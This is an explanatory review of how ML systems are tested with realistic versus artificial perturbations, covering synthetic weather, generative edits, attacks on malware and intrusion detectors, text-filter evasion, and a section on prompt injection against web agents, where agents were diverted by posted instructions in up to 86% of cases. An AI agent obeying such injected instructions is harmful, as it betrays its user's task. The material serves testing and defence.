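Rain and snow have no equally simple equation, because drops and flakes differ in size, speed and distance. Hasan and Peng (2026) set the strength of the synthetic weather in *CrowdCC*, a benchmark for crowd-counting software, by comparing it with photographs of real weather.

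They compared labelled rain and snow photographs from an existing crowd dataset with clear ones to find simple statistics that distinguished them. They chose contrast and colour saturation for rain, and brightness and saturation for snow. They then required all three severities of synthetic rain and snow, even the heaviest, to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs on the statistics chosen for that weather.

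This is better than choosing a level by eye, but two statistics are a weak test of realism. A plain grey filter that lowered contrast and saturation by the right amounts would pass, even if the image showed no raindrops. The percentile limits also exclude the most extreme real weather, which an unattended system may need to survive. Hasan and Peng call the benchmark a controlled stress test and caution that its rankings may not carry over to natural weather.

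For other corruptions, they used settings familiar to camera engineers. They simulated low light by multiplying the exposure by 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, and video compression by using the standard quality setting of the H.264 format. They scaled several more corruptions to the crowd-counting task. The strongest motion blur is a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring heads, or about 4 pixels in one dataset and 9 in another. Blurring both datasets by the same number of pixels would have made the denser crowds far harder to count.

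Different changes at the same severity level raised the error by different amounts. Across 26 models, blurring the distant part of the crowd raised the counting error by 18% at the lowest severity and 182% at the highest. Shadows raised it by only 11.5% on average over all three severity levels.

### Generative editing and world models

Filters and equations produce only the effects that somebody programmed, whereas a generative model learns from real pictures what a condition looks like and redraws a scene to match. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) uses such a model to fill gaps in a test set. In its weather experiments, the set had 1,000 pictures of clear weather and only 100 of rain or snow. The model turned clear driving scenes into rainy or snowy ones.

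A world model goes further by generating video in which the scene develops over time. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, adapted one to change the weather in driving videos. The difficulty is that nobody has films of the same traffic in both sun and snow from which a model could learn. They worked around it in four steps:

1. Take real videos of bad weather and use editing software to make an artificial clear version of each.
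2. Train the model to turn each artificial clear version back into the real video. The target is genuine footage, so the model learns how real spray and snow behave.
3. Use the trained model to add weather to real clear videos, train it in the reverse direction on those pairs, and use the results to replace the artificial clear versions with more realistic ones.
4. Reward the model for keeping lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in the same places.

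The resulting videos include splashing tyres, moving windscreen wipers and reflections on wet roads, which would be laborious to program by hand.

To calculate the reward, a separate program outlines each kind of object before and after the edit, then divides the area where the outlines overlap by the total area they cover. If a pedestrian covered 1,000 pixels before and 900 after, with 850 in common, the score is 850 / 1,050, or 0.81. Ning and colleagues found this score unreliable for comparing clear weather with bad weather, because real snow also hides people and lane markings, so they calculated it on outputs that mostly kept the original weather. The reward trains the model to preserve scenes in general, but does not confirm that any particular snowy video still contains every pedestrian.

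Generative models also give the tester little control over severity. *IntrinsicWeather* (2025) adjusts the strength of the weather by moving between points in a space that a model learned from images and their descriptions. A setting halfway between two points has no fixed visibility in metres, so a tester cannot specify how thick the fog should be. The fog equation is better for testing how far a system can see, and a world model is better for effects that have no simple equation.

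### Recordings

A recording made in real fog includes effects that the simulations leave out, such as patchy fog, moisture on the lens and the glow of other cars' headlights. However, *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) calls the cost of gathering and labelling real bad-weather data "prohibitive". Sakaridis and colleagues produced 20,550 synthetic foggy pictures but collected and labelled only 101 real ones.

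Real recordings also seldom come with a clear-weather version of the same scene. If a car fails to detect a cyclist in fog, the tester cannot be sure that it would have detected the cyclist on a sunny day. A fixed camera that films one junction for weeks can supply rough pairs of clear and foggy scenes, although the traffic will differ.

Outdoors, the tester cannot choose how thick the fog is but can record it with a visibility sensor next to the camera. Weather reports are less suitable because the camera may have faced thinner fog than reported. According to the Met Office, human observers report the lowest value if visibility varies with direction. A fog chamber offers more control. Sakaridis and colleagues mention a small prototype that held fog at stable visibility levels to test drivers' reactions, but such a chamber has no room for a busy junction.

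People who label a foggy picture can mark only what they see, so the labels will omit any object that the fog hides completely, and a model that misses the object will be scored as correct. To prevent this, a tester can place objects at measured positions, or label each object from a later frame in which the car is closer to it.

### Novel changes and realistic ones

ImageNet-C was also meant to show how models cope with damage they have never seen. That worked while researchers trained models on clean, curated photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that it no longer works, because modern models train on internet pictures, many of which are blurred, noisy or compressed.

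The researchers searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web pictures, and easily found examples resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. By a standard measure of the difference between collections of pictures, ImageNet-C is about 40 from LAION, while their own replacement is about 70. Modern models all do well on ImageNet-C but differ widely on the replacement. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect experience with blur and noise rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar images.

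The replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that rarely occur even on the web. To check that the distorted images could still be classified, Li and colleagues further trained one large model on the distortions. The table shows the model's accuracy, in percent, before and after this training on 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat".

| Distortion | What it does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
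| Mosaic | Rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different picture of similar colour | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as bent vertical line segments | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the picture and its colours | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
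| Stickers | Covers it with pieces of other pictures | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The improvement proves that the distorted pictures still contain usable information, but not that the object itself is still recognisable. Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained model relied on cues that people would not use, such as the background.

They also ran 11,400 trials with 19 people in a laboratory. Each person saw a picture for up to 2.5 seconds and then chose one of the 16 classes. The best models clearly beat the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. Their scores were similar on the other three distortions, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The models often made different mistakes from people, so their high scores do not mean that they recognise pictures the way people do. The time limit may have lowered people's scores, but a system that must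 react in traffic has no more time than that.

The more realistic a distortion is, the less likely it is to be new to the model. If a model was trained on much of the web, its training data probably includes most realistic kinds of damage, so a distortion that is certain to be new has to be strange, such as a mosaic effect that a car would never encounter on the road.

Whether the test conditions must be new to the model depends on the purpose of the test. If an operator wants to know whether a system works in fog, it does not matter that the model saw fog in training. That may even be reassuring, as long as the model did not train on the test images or learn patterns specific to the fog filter. Novelty matters when testing for conditions that nobody thought to list. LAION-C is a reasonable substitute for those conditions, but Li and colleagues do not show that a model that handles mosaics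 will also handle an unforeseen event on the road. LAION-C would also lose its novelty if developers trained on it, and Li and colleagues ask them not to.

### Weighing the direction of a change

If a norm-bounded test allowed changes large enough to cover fog and heavy blur, it would also allow changes that turn one object into another. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (CVPR 2025), Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues propose the projected displacement (PD) threat model, which limits changes based on their direction as well as their size.

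For each picture x, the method takes 50 representative training pictures from every other class and treats the straight line from x to each of them as an unsafe direction. The threat of a change δ is

threat(x, δ) = the largest value, over all these pictures x′, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½ · ‖x′ − x‖)

where u is the direction from x to x′ and ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far the change moves the picture in that direction. Moving halfway to a picture of another class gives a threat of at least 1. Suppose there is only one such picture, 10 units away. A change of 6 units straight towards it has a threat of 6 / 5, or 1.2. A change of 6 units at right angles to that line has a threat of 0, although the two are equally large.

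Muthukumar and colleagues demonstrate this on a photograph of a rose hip. They changed it in four ways, each with the same L∞ size of 240/255. The threat was 0.38 for altered colour saturation, 0.82 for Gaussian noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for a change towards a picture of another class. This ranking is sensible, but the suggested limit of 1 would exclude the motion blur, even though the blurred photograph still shows a rose hip. The researchers acknowledge that a single cut-off is coarse.

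They also ran AutoAttack on six robust ImageNet models with an L∞ budget of 16/255, then moved each damaging change into the set with a threat of at most 1. The best model's robust accuracy rose from 25% to 32%. An increase was inevitable because the combined limits allow fewer perturbations, so the change in ranking is more informative. XCiT-L12 came last under the L∞ limit alone, with 4% to another model's 5%, but overtook that model under the combined limits, by 17% to 13%. The scores under the combined limits are probably too high, since AutoAttack did not use the threat limit in its search.

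The PD threat model is meant to assess whether a change to an image keeps the correct answer the same, not whether the change could happen in practice. Random noise therefore has a low threat even if no camera would produce it. The threat model may also miss changes that destroy evidence without making the object resemble another class, such as a grey rectangle covering the whole object. Testers can use it to discard some invalid images automatically, but they need other checks to find the rest.

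### When the object is no longer visible

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) gives Riccio and Tonella's definition of an invalid test input as one that human experts cannot confidently recognise and label. Adding dense snow or a large sticker to an image can easily make it invalid.

To check whether a changed picture is still recognizable, the tester can show it to people without the original or its label and ask what it contains. If they cannot tell, the tester should remove the picture from the test or change the expected answer. In a test of a complete car, the new answer might be to slow down because the road ahead is no longer visible.

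Hasan and Peng updated the correct answers in *CrowdCC* for the seven corruptions that crop, warp or cover the crowd. Suppose a photograph shows 500 people, a banner hides 100 of them, and the model counts 380. The error is 120 against the original count of 500, but 20 against the 400 people still visible. Hasan and Peng also divided the error by the visible share of the crowd to make it comparable with results on the full picture. In this example, dividing 20 by 0.8 gives 25. Cropping removed up to 80% of the people in their tests, so keeping the old answers would have made the results meaningless.

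Labels can also end up in the wrong place. Becker and colleagues warn that elastic stretching moves the objects in a picture but not the boxes that mark their correct positions, so a detector that finds the moved object exactly may still get a lower score. The tester should stretch the boxes in the same way or leave this filter out of detection tests.

### When the edit changes the object

Test tools built on generative models can produce images that differ more from the original than those from tools that make only minor changes. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* that the quality of these images depends heavily on the training data. One of the tools they compared worked on small images but could not handle ImageNet.

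Estimates of how often generated pictures still match their labels vary widely. *DILLEMA* (2025) presents a tool that edits photographs with language and image models. When people checked 300 of its edited ImageNet pictures, they found one that no longer matched its label. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), people accepted 11 of 25 generated handwritten digits, or 44%. The share rose to 80% when the generator stayed closer to typical digits.

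The samples differ, as do the tools and pictures. The 300 photographs were a random selection of everything *DILLEMA* had generated, while each digit was a case in which the classifier had changed its answer. Invalid pictures are more common among failures, because if a change turns a 7 into a 1, a classifier that correctly answers 1 is counted as wrong. If 1% of all pictures are invalid and a model fails on 2%, up to half of its failures could be false alarms.

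Testers should check the failures and a sample of the successes separately for invalid edits. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 edited pictures wrong, and people find that 60 of those 200 are invalid. They also check 100 of the 800 successes and find 5 invalid, which suggests about 40 among all 800. Excluding the invalid pictures leaves 140 failures out of about 900, which lowers the failure rate from 20% to about 15.6%.

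The people who checked the digits were shown the intended class and asked whether the picture was a valid example of it, which may have encouraged them to say yes. Asking "What is this?" instead would be a stricter test.

Software can reduce the work of checking changed images. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* describes a classifier that compares each changed picture with its original on several measures of similarity and refers it to a person only when the classifier's confidence is low. Mortimer and Maehlisch (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Image Augmentation for Semantic Segmentation in Outdoor Robotics*, use a generative model to add snow to outdoor scenes, then use segmentation models, which label each region of a picture, to reject results with invented content. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* limits invented content by blending each edited picture with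 its original. All three methods can miss a small but important change, such as a traffic light that turns from red to green.

### When the method causes the error

A model may also fail because of a flaw the tester introduced when making the picture. ImageNet-C stores its pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. The tester can measure the effect of this damage by saving the clean pictures in the same way and testing the model on them.

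The same idea works for simulated fog. With visibility set to 100 kilometres, the program should leave a street scene almost unchanged. If the model's answers change anyway, the cause may be a step other than the fog equation, such as resizing or colour conversion. This control will not reveal holes in the fog, which appear only when the fog is thick. To find those, the tester can produce the same fog twice, once with the raw distances and once with repaired ones, and see whether the error disappears.

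Testers can check how much a generative model's redrawing affects results by having it redraw a clear scene as a clear scene. Suppose a detector misses 4% of pedestrians in the original videos, 9% after this clear-to-clear control and 15% after a clear-to-snow edit. Redrawing alone then accounts for about 5 of the 11 additional percentage points. Without the control, a tester would attribute all 11 to the snow.

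## Making realistic changes to files, network traffic and text

Testers who alter files, network traffic or text have to check that the changed input could exist before they count a wrong answer as a model failure. A photograph with altered pixels is still a photograph, but changing a single byte of a program can stop it from running, and an altered table of network measurements can contain numbers that no real traffic would produce.

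### Numbers that no traffic could produce

A botnet is a group of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. Some detectors look for botnets by summarising each computer's traffic as a list of numbers. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, give a rule that three of these numbers must obey:

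total bytes = connections × bytes per connection

Suppose an infected computer makes 40 connections averaging 300 bytes each, or 12,000 bytes in total. PGD treats these three numbers as independent, like pixels. If it can change each by up to 5%, it might produce the second row of this table.

| Version | Connections | Bytes per connection | Total bytes | Could it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original traffic | 40 | 300 | 12,000 | Yes |
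| PGD with a 5% limit | 38 | 315 | 12,600 | No, because 38 × 315 is 11,970 |
| Same, with the total recalculated | 38 | 315 | 11,970 | Only if the malware can manage with two fewer connections |
| Original plus ten connections of 550 bytes | 50 | 350 | 17,500 | Yes |

Recalculating the total makes the figures consistent, but the attacker may need the two connections that this change removes. Adding harmless connections is much easier. It raises the number of connections by 25%, the average by 17% and the total by 46%, so a test that only allows changes of up to 5% would exclude the most practical change in the table.

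*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) automates this kind of repair. Its program finds the number that would help the attacker most if changed, changes it, and recalculates every number that depends on it. If the result is too far from the original, the program halves the change and tries again. In one experiment, adding 12 connections was enough to change a detector's output from malicious to benign.

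Another simple rule is that an average must lie between the smallest and largest values. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) enforces a similar rule by correcting records marked as using two network protocols at once. *PLAA* (2026), a study of attacks on traffic detectors, treats such rules as more important than similarity to the original traffic.

Dyrmishi and colleagues checked their botnet examples against a set of these rules. All the examples from *FENCE* obeyed the rules, and none from PGD did. Obeying the rules is necessary but not sufficient, as the third row of the table shows.

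Realistic changes also take longer to make. In the same study, PGD took 0.12 seconds per botnet example and *FENCE* took 0.95. For Windows malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds, while a method that altered real files took 45.3, or 22,650 times as long. An expert in the field also has to write the rules. The extra time and expertise required are the main practical argument for using artificial perturbations in this area, provided that results with them predict how a model performs under realistic changes.

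### Feature space and problem space

A model's features are the numbers it receives, and the feature space is the set of all possible lists of these numbers. The problem space contains the real objects, such as programs, data packets or emails. In the example above, PGD worked in feature space, while adding connections is a change in problem space.

The feature mapping φ turns a real object z into a list of features x = φ(z). For most software, nobody can run φ backwards to get a program from a list of features. A tester may therefore know which features would fool the model without knowing how to build a program that has them, or whether one can exist.

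Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out what a realistic attack requires. The attacker looks for a sequence of changes T that minimises

f(φ(T(z)))

where f is below zero if the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The changes must satisfy four conditions:

1. Available transformations: the attacker can actually make the changes. For example, someone may be able to add code to a program but not remove any.
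2. Preserved semantics: the object still does its job. Since no general method can prove that two programs behave identically, the attacker runs a set of tests on both versions.
3. Plausibility: the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
4. Robustness to preprocessing: the changes survive whatever happens to the object before it reaches the model. One earlier attack added unused permission requests to Android apps, which a simple clean-up program could remove.

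When no person inspects the input, the third condition restricts the attacker only if software makes a similar check. The other three conditions apply either way.

Formally, the fourth condition is A(T(z)) = T(z), which means that the preprocessing step A does not alter the changed object T(z). This is stricter than a tester needs, because an attack may still work after compression has slightly altered every byte of a file. It is better to run the real preprocessing and then check the model's answer.

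Meeting the conditions usually changes more features than the attacker intended. If x is the original list of features and δ the intended change, the real object has the features

x + δ + η

where η stands for the side effects. In the botnet example, the attacker wanted ten more connections (δ) and also got a larger total and a higher average (η). Side effects can help or hurt the attacker, who often cannot calculate them in advance.

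Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a successful attack also exists in feature space under the same constraints. They also prove that such a feature-space attack guarantees a real one if the attacker can produce every allowed combination of features. Someone who uploads an image can do this because they can set each pixel separately, but someone who alters a program generally cannot.

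A feature-space test could therefore prove a system safe if it covered every combination that an attacker can produce and missed no successful attack. A test that allows only small changes does not cover every combination. The added connections in the botnet example fall far outside a 5% limit, so a model could pass a test with that limit and still miss them.

To show that realistic attacks are feasible, Pierazzi and colleagues took code from harmless Android apps and added it to malicious ones. Using a collection of 170,000 apps, they evaded a well-known malware classifier and a version that its designers had hardened against attack. Altering each app took a few minutes on average. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the classifier, so the result doesn't show what criminals usually do.

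### A malware detector in daily use

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested part of Gmail's malware detection with the permission of Google, where most of them worked. Gmail first compares attachments with known malware. A model called Magika then identifies the file type so that the system can send the file to a scanner specialised in that type. It was fair to assume that an attacker had full knowledge of Magika, because Google had published the version that Gmail used.

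The researchers targeted Magika rather than the scanners. They used gradients to find small changes that made it mistake one type of file for another, so that the file would go to the wrong scanner.

A first test, on 1,130 files of 113 types, did not require the files to keep working. Changing five bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases. A second test used seven common formats and allowed only changes that left the format intact and did not affect what the file did. The attack then needed 13 bytes to reach 90%, and with no limit on the number of bytes it always succeeded. Requiring the files to keep working therefore made the attack only slightly harder.

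The 90% figure measures how often the attack fooled Magika, not how often malware reached an inbox. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the whole system once, when a malicious PDF arrived at a second account they controlled. The PDF also had to get past other checks, and the researchers had chosen a file that popular antivirus programs did not already detect.

Google responded by changing the production model. Retraining it in private was not enough, because attacks built on one retrained copy still fooled another 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, and attackers who trained more copies did better. Adversarial training against changes of up to 15 bytes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%, a large loss for a service that scans billions of emails. The team instead scrambled each input with a secret key before the model classified it. Even a well-resourced attacker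 without the key then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google deployed this defence, and the published attacks no longer work.

Nasr and colleagues accept that an attacker with full access to the new model could still succeed. They confirmed that the malware in their demonstration files remained harmful, but did not confirm this for every format.

They point out that a file with 1,000 changed bytes is a good attack if it still works, so the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of realism. They counted bytes anyway, to measure how fragile a model is and to compare defences fairly. These are sound reasons to keep a size limit when testing an unattended system.

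### Are attacks on intrusion detectors practical?

A network intrusion detector watches traffic for signs of an attack. Many studies test these detectors with FGSM and PGD. After reviewing research published since 2022, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, conclude that such attacks would rarely work outside a laboratory, for several reasons:

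- An outsider can send packets but cannot edit the features that the detector computes from them.
- The outsider usually doesn't know which features the detector uses. Some depend on the replies of the victim's computer, which the attacker does not control.
- Detectors report to the network's administrators, so an outsider cannot try out changes and watch the results.
- Changed packets may stop working. The receiving computer discards a packet with a faulty header, and altering the contents may make the attack harmless.

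Researchers have found three more practical approaches, each with a drawback. Attackers can pad their packets at random, but this sometimes makes the traffic easier to detect. They can infer the detector's behaviour from side signals such as response times, but these vary with the load on the network, and attackers who watch them for long risk discovery. They can also train their own model and hope that attacks on it will work on the detector too, but the study that did this gave the attacker half of the target's training data, which a real attacker would rarely have.

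Detectors also change as they are retrained, which hinders attackers but is not a reliable defence. The researchers retrained three detectors daily and attacked them with gradients from an earlier day. Attacks with current gradients reduced accuracy sharply, but after one day of retraining all three detectors were back above 90%. The experiment covered three days of a dataset from 2018, and the attacker did not adapt. At Gmail, attacks on several copies of the model at once worked much better against a retrained model than attacks on one copy.

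Some attackers need very little information, which is the strongest reply to the claim that such attacks are impractical. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) presents an attack on traffic detectors that relies only on whether the system drops the malicious packets. Automation makes this kind of attack easier, because a detector that blocks traffic by itself reveals every decision, while one that only alerts an administrator gives an outsider no feedback. Testers should therefore check what an outsider can learn from the system's actions.

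Gradient attacks may also be useful as a test even if no criminal uses them. In a second paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) again concede that the attacks are impractical but use them as a worst case. They argue that a detector that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well against a weaker one. Across about 2,200 configurations, they found that small networks with few features were the hardest to fool.

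This argument works only if the attack finds the worst case. The paper attributes part of the robustness of its best design to gradient masking, which hides damaging changes from FGSM and PGD without removing them. All the paper's attacks relied on gradients, so the design may be less robust than it looks. The worst case must also include the changes that real attackers make, and in network traffic these can be large.

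### Three ways to change a text

The phrase "poorly executed comedy", which Dyrmishi and colleagues use as an example, shows the main options.

| Change | Result | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "pKorly executed comedy" | A keyboard |
| Synonym replacement | "faintly executed comedy" | A list of synonyms or a language model |
| Rewording | "a comedy made with little skill" | A writer or a language model |

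The first two results come from attack programs, and the third is an illustration. Only the first is misspelt, but a reader can still tell what it means, whereas "faintly executed" in the second hardly means anything.

Researchers disagree about which changes to text are realistic. Dyrmishi and colleagues classify synonym replacement as realistic and spelling changes as unrealistic. They ran successful attacks through a proofreading program, which filtered out 87.4% of the spelling attacks and 7.31% of the synonym attacks. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020), a benchmark of spelling-level attacks, takes the opposite view, arguing that a spammer could not find the right synonyms without knowing the model or querying it freely.

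There is better evidence that people use spelling changes. Gilmer and colleagues cite research on spammers who deliberately misspelt words that filters associate with spam. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) takes its changes from text that people wrote. The proofreading result matters if the system corrects spelling before the text reaches the model, a case covered by the fourth condition of Pierazzi and colleagues. Otherwise, the model receives the misspelt text unaltered. A system that rejected misspelt messages would also reject many legitimate ones.

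### The case against imperceptible changes to text

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) base their argument in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* on what an attacker wants. Someone who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and still insult the reader. The reader may notice odd spelling or an irrelevant sentence at the end but will still understand the insult. Limiting how much the text may change therefore excludes attacks that would succeed.

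They therefore rank fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and making few queries above small changes and good grammar as goals for an attacker. They still think the lower-ranked goals matter, since spam and fake news work better if they read naturally. They also accept synonym attacks for other purposes, such as testing how well a model handles unusual wording.

To test this view, they collected ten datasets on security tasks such as spotting spam, fake reviews and abuse. They trained a language model called BERT on each and compared seven attack settings. Their own attack, ROCKET, relies on simple tricks that people already use online. The attacks had access only to the model's decisions. Human judges rated whether the changed texts kept their harmful meaning, on a scale where 2 means that all of them did. The table gives these scores for fake reviews and abuse, with attack success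 rates and numbers of queries for one set of abusive tweets.

| Attack | Type of change | Meaning kept, fake reviews | Meaning kept, abuse | Success on tweets (%) | Queries per tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Synonyms | 1.71 | 0.87 | 10.4 | 78 |
| PWWS | Synonyms | 1.27 | 0.94 | 9.9 | 107 |
| SememePSO | Words of similar meaning | 1.56 | 0.69 | 66.9 | 233 |
| BERT-Attack | Words a model suggests | 0.45 | 0.35 | 56.8 | 139 |
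| DeepWordBug, lower setting | Spelling | 2.00 | 1.45 | 56.4 | 21 |
| DeepWordBug, higher setting | Spelling | 2.00 | 1.03 | 85.4 | 22 |
| ROCKET | Spelling and added words | 1.78 | 1.98 | 72.4 | 19 |

Word replacement damaged the meaning far more than spelling changes did, especially in abusive text, where the harm often lies in a single word. Spelling changes can also damage the meaning. At its higher setting, DeepWordBug fooled the model more often but kept less of the meaning. ROCKET had a high success rate, though not the highest on these tweets, and it needed few queries and left the meaning almost intact.

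No attack succeeded more than 6.5% of the time on either spam dataset, so simple tricks do not defeat every filter. Chen and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old, and newer models may handle misspelling better.

The argument has had limited effect on practice. *Q-FAKER* (2025) presents a newer attack and tests it on the same datasets, but still measures the quality of its texts by similarity, fluency and grammar.

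Current tests should include rewording, because anyone with a chatbot can now reword a message in seconds. In 2022, Chen and colleagues considered it unlikely in real attacks because it required a paraphrasing model. The paraphrases that Lan and colleagues tried on Jev rarely caused errors, although an attacker who can see which versions get through may do better.

### Checking that the meaning survives

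Automatic similarity scores are a weak check on whether a change preserves meaning. *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints*, from the documentation for the TextAttack testing toolkit, summarises a study of two leading attacks that replace words with synonyms. Their changes often failed to preserve the meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. According to the study's surveys of readers, preserving meaning would require much higher similarity scores than testers usually demand. But stricter limits would exclude some valid changes, because adding a sentence to an insult can lower the similarity score without making the text less insulting.

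As with pictures, it is safer to ask people, and the question should fit the task. Readers can be asked whether an altered abusive message is still abusive, or whether they can still tell what an altered spam message is offering and how to buy it. Suppose an attack gets 57 of 100 abusive posts past a filter, but readers find that only 20 of the 57 are still abusive. The attack success rate is then 20%, because letting the other 37 through was correct.

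### Agents that read unattended

An AI agent is a language model that can act, for example by opening web pages, sending messages or running programs. It reads text from strangers as it works, and some of that text may contain instructions meant to draw it away from its user's task. Researchers call this attack prompt injection.

An attacker may hide such text from a user who is watching the screen, for example by making it the same colour as the page. If the agent works alone, the attacker can instead put the text in an ordinary, visible comment or email. Other visitors may see the comment, but they can't stop the agent and may not realise that the comment is aimed at one. A test limited to hidden text would miss these attacks. So would a test limited to slight edits of an existing page, because the attacker writes the comment from scratch.

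The choice of perturbations should depend on what a stranger can write and where. For example, someone who can post a review on a shop's website cannot rewrite the shop's own pages or the user's instructions. Usually the agent should finish the user's task and ignore the stranger's. The correct behaviour is less clear if the user has asked the agent to act on messages, because some requests from strangers are then legitimate.

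Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) built *WASP*, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks on working copies of a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. The attacker can add only what an ordinary user could post. Simple instructions written by people diverted the agents at least partly in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to achieve the attacker's goal, which the researchers call "security by incompetence".

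That protection is likely to shrink as agents become more capable, unless they also become better at ignoring such instructions. A tester should therefore record separately how often an agent starts to follow a stranger's instructions and how often it finishes. If an agent often starts but rarely finishes, a more capable model in the same system could do worse on the test.

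## Checking whether artificial changes predict the effect of realistic ones

Artificial changes take less time and effort to produce than realistic ones, so testers would like to use them instead. Whether this works depends on what the changes are for.

Artificial changes can help someone choose between models if they rank the models as realistic changes would, and can help improve a model if adding them to its training data protects it against realistic changes. The same changes can do one without the other. In *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about videos. Some models ranked differently in simulated and real bad weather, yet training on the simulated videos raised one model's accuracy on real ones from 76.7% to 81.1%.

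### Ranking models for bad weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared 26 combinations of network designs for labelling every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken in ordinary weather in and around Germany. For the artificial test, the researchers applied the 15 ImageNet-C filters to Cityscapes photographs at severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. For the realistic test, they ran the same models on ACDC, a collection of photographs taken at night and in real rain, snow and fog.

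The table gives the Pearson correlation between the models' scores on the two tests. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 filters | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

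The overall correlation of 0.759 means that the artificial scores account for about 58% of the variation in the real ones, and the correlation varies greatly between conditions. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the overall figure that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers need not photograph bad weather. The frost filter was a better guide than the fog filter to which model copes best with real fog, perhaps partly because the fog filter ignores distance. The brightness filter matched night poorly, as expected, since it makes pictures lighter.

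With only 26 models, the figures are also imprecise. If the models were independent, a 95% interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and from 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. Many of the models share components, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The synthetic snow ranked the models best even though it does not look much like the real snow in ACDC, so nobody could have picked it out by eye. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) found a similar gap between appearance and usefulness. People preferred its simulated fog to an older kind in 93% of 440 comparisons. But when each kind was used to prepare a detector for real fog, with the same distance estimates, the results differed by no more than those of repeated training runs.

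### When better models win every test

A high correlation can arise even if the artificial changes have nothing in common with the realistic ones, because good models tend to do well on every test. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of five invented models.

| Model | Clear pictures | Simulated fog | Real fog | Lost in simulated fog | Lost in real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 90 | 78 | 74 | 12 | 16 |
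| G | 80 | 70 | 62 | 10 | 18 |
| H | 70 | 56 | 56 | 14 | 14 |
| I | 60 | 49 | 43 | 11 | 17 |
| J | 50 | 37 | 35 | 13 | 15 |

The models rank in the same order, F to J, on clear pictures, in simulated fog and in real fog, so the agreement between the two fog tests may only reflect how well the models do without fog. The losses in the last two columns put the models in opposite orders, with G losing least in simulated fog and most in real fog. The simulated test would therefore help a buyer choose the best model, F, but it would mislead an engineer who copied G's training method to make models tolerate fog.

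Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced a measure that removes this effect. They first plotted the accuracy of 78 ordinary models on the usual ImageNet test against their accuracy on a new one, and fitted a line. The line gives β(a), the accuracy on the new test that one would expect from a model with accuracy a on the usual test. The effective robustness of a model f is whatever it achieves beyond that:

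ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the usual test and acc₂ its accuracy on the new one. Suppose one model scores 80% on the usual test and 75% on the new one, while another scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary models with those starting points typically reach 68% and 79%, the effective robustness of the 80% model is +7 points and that of the 90% model is −3, although the latter is still slightly more accurate on the new test.

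The study covered 204 models in 213 test conditions. The realistic tests used unmodified images, such as those in ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected by following the original ImageNet procedure. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² of 1.00). Taori and colleagues therefore looked at effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 beyond what its standard accuracy predicts. Effective robustness had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05, close to zero, with robustness to norm-bounded attacks.

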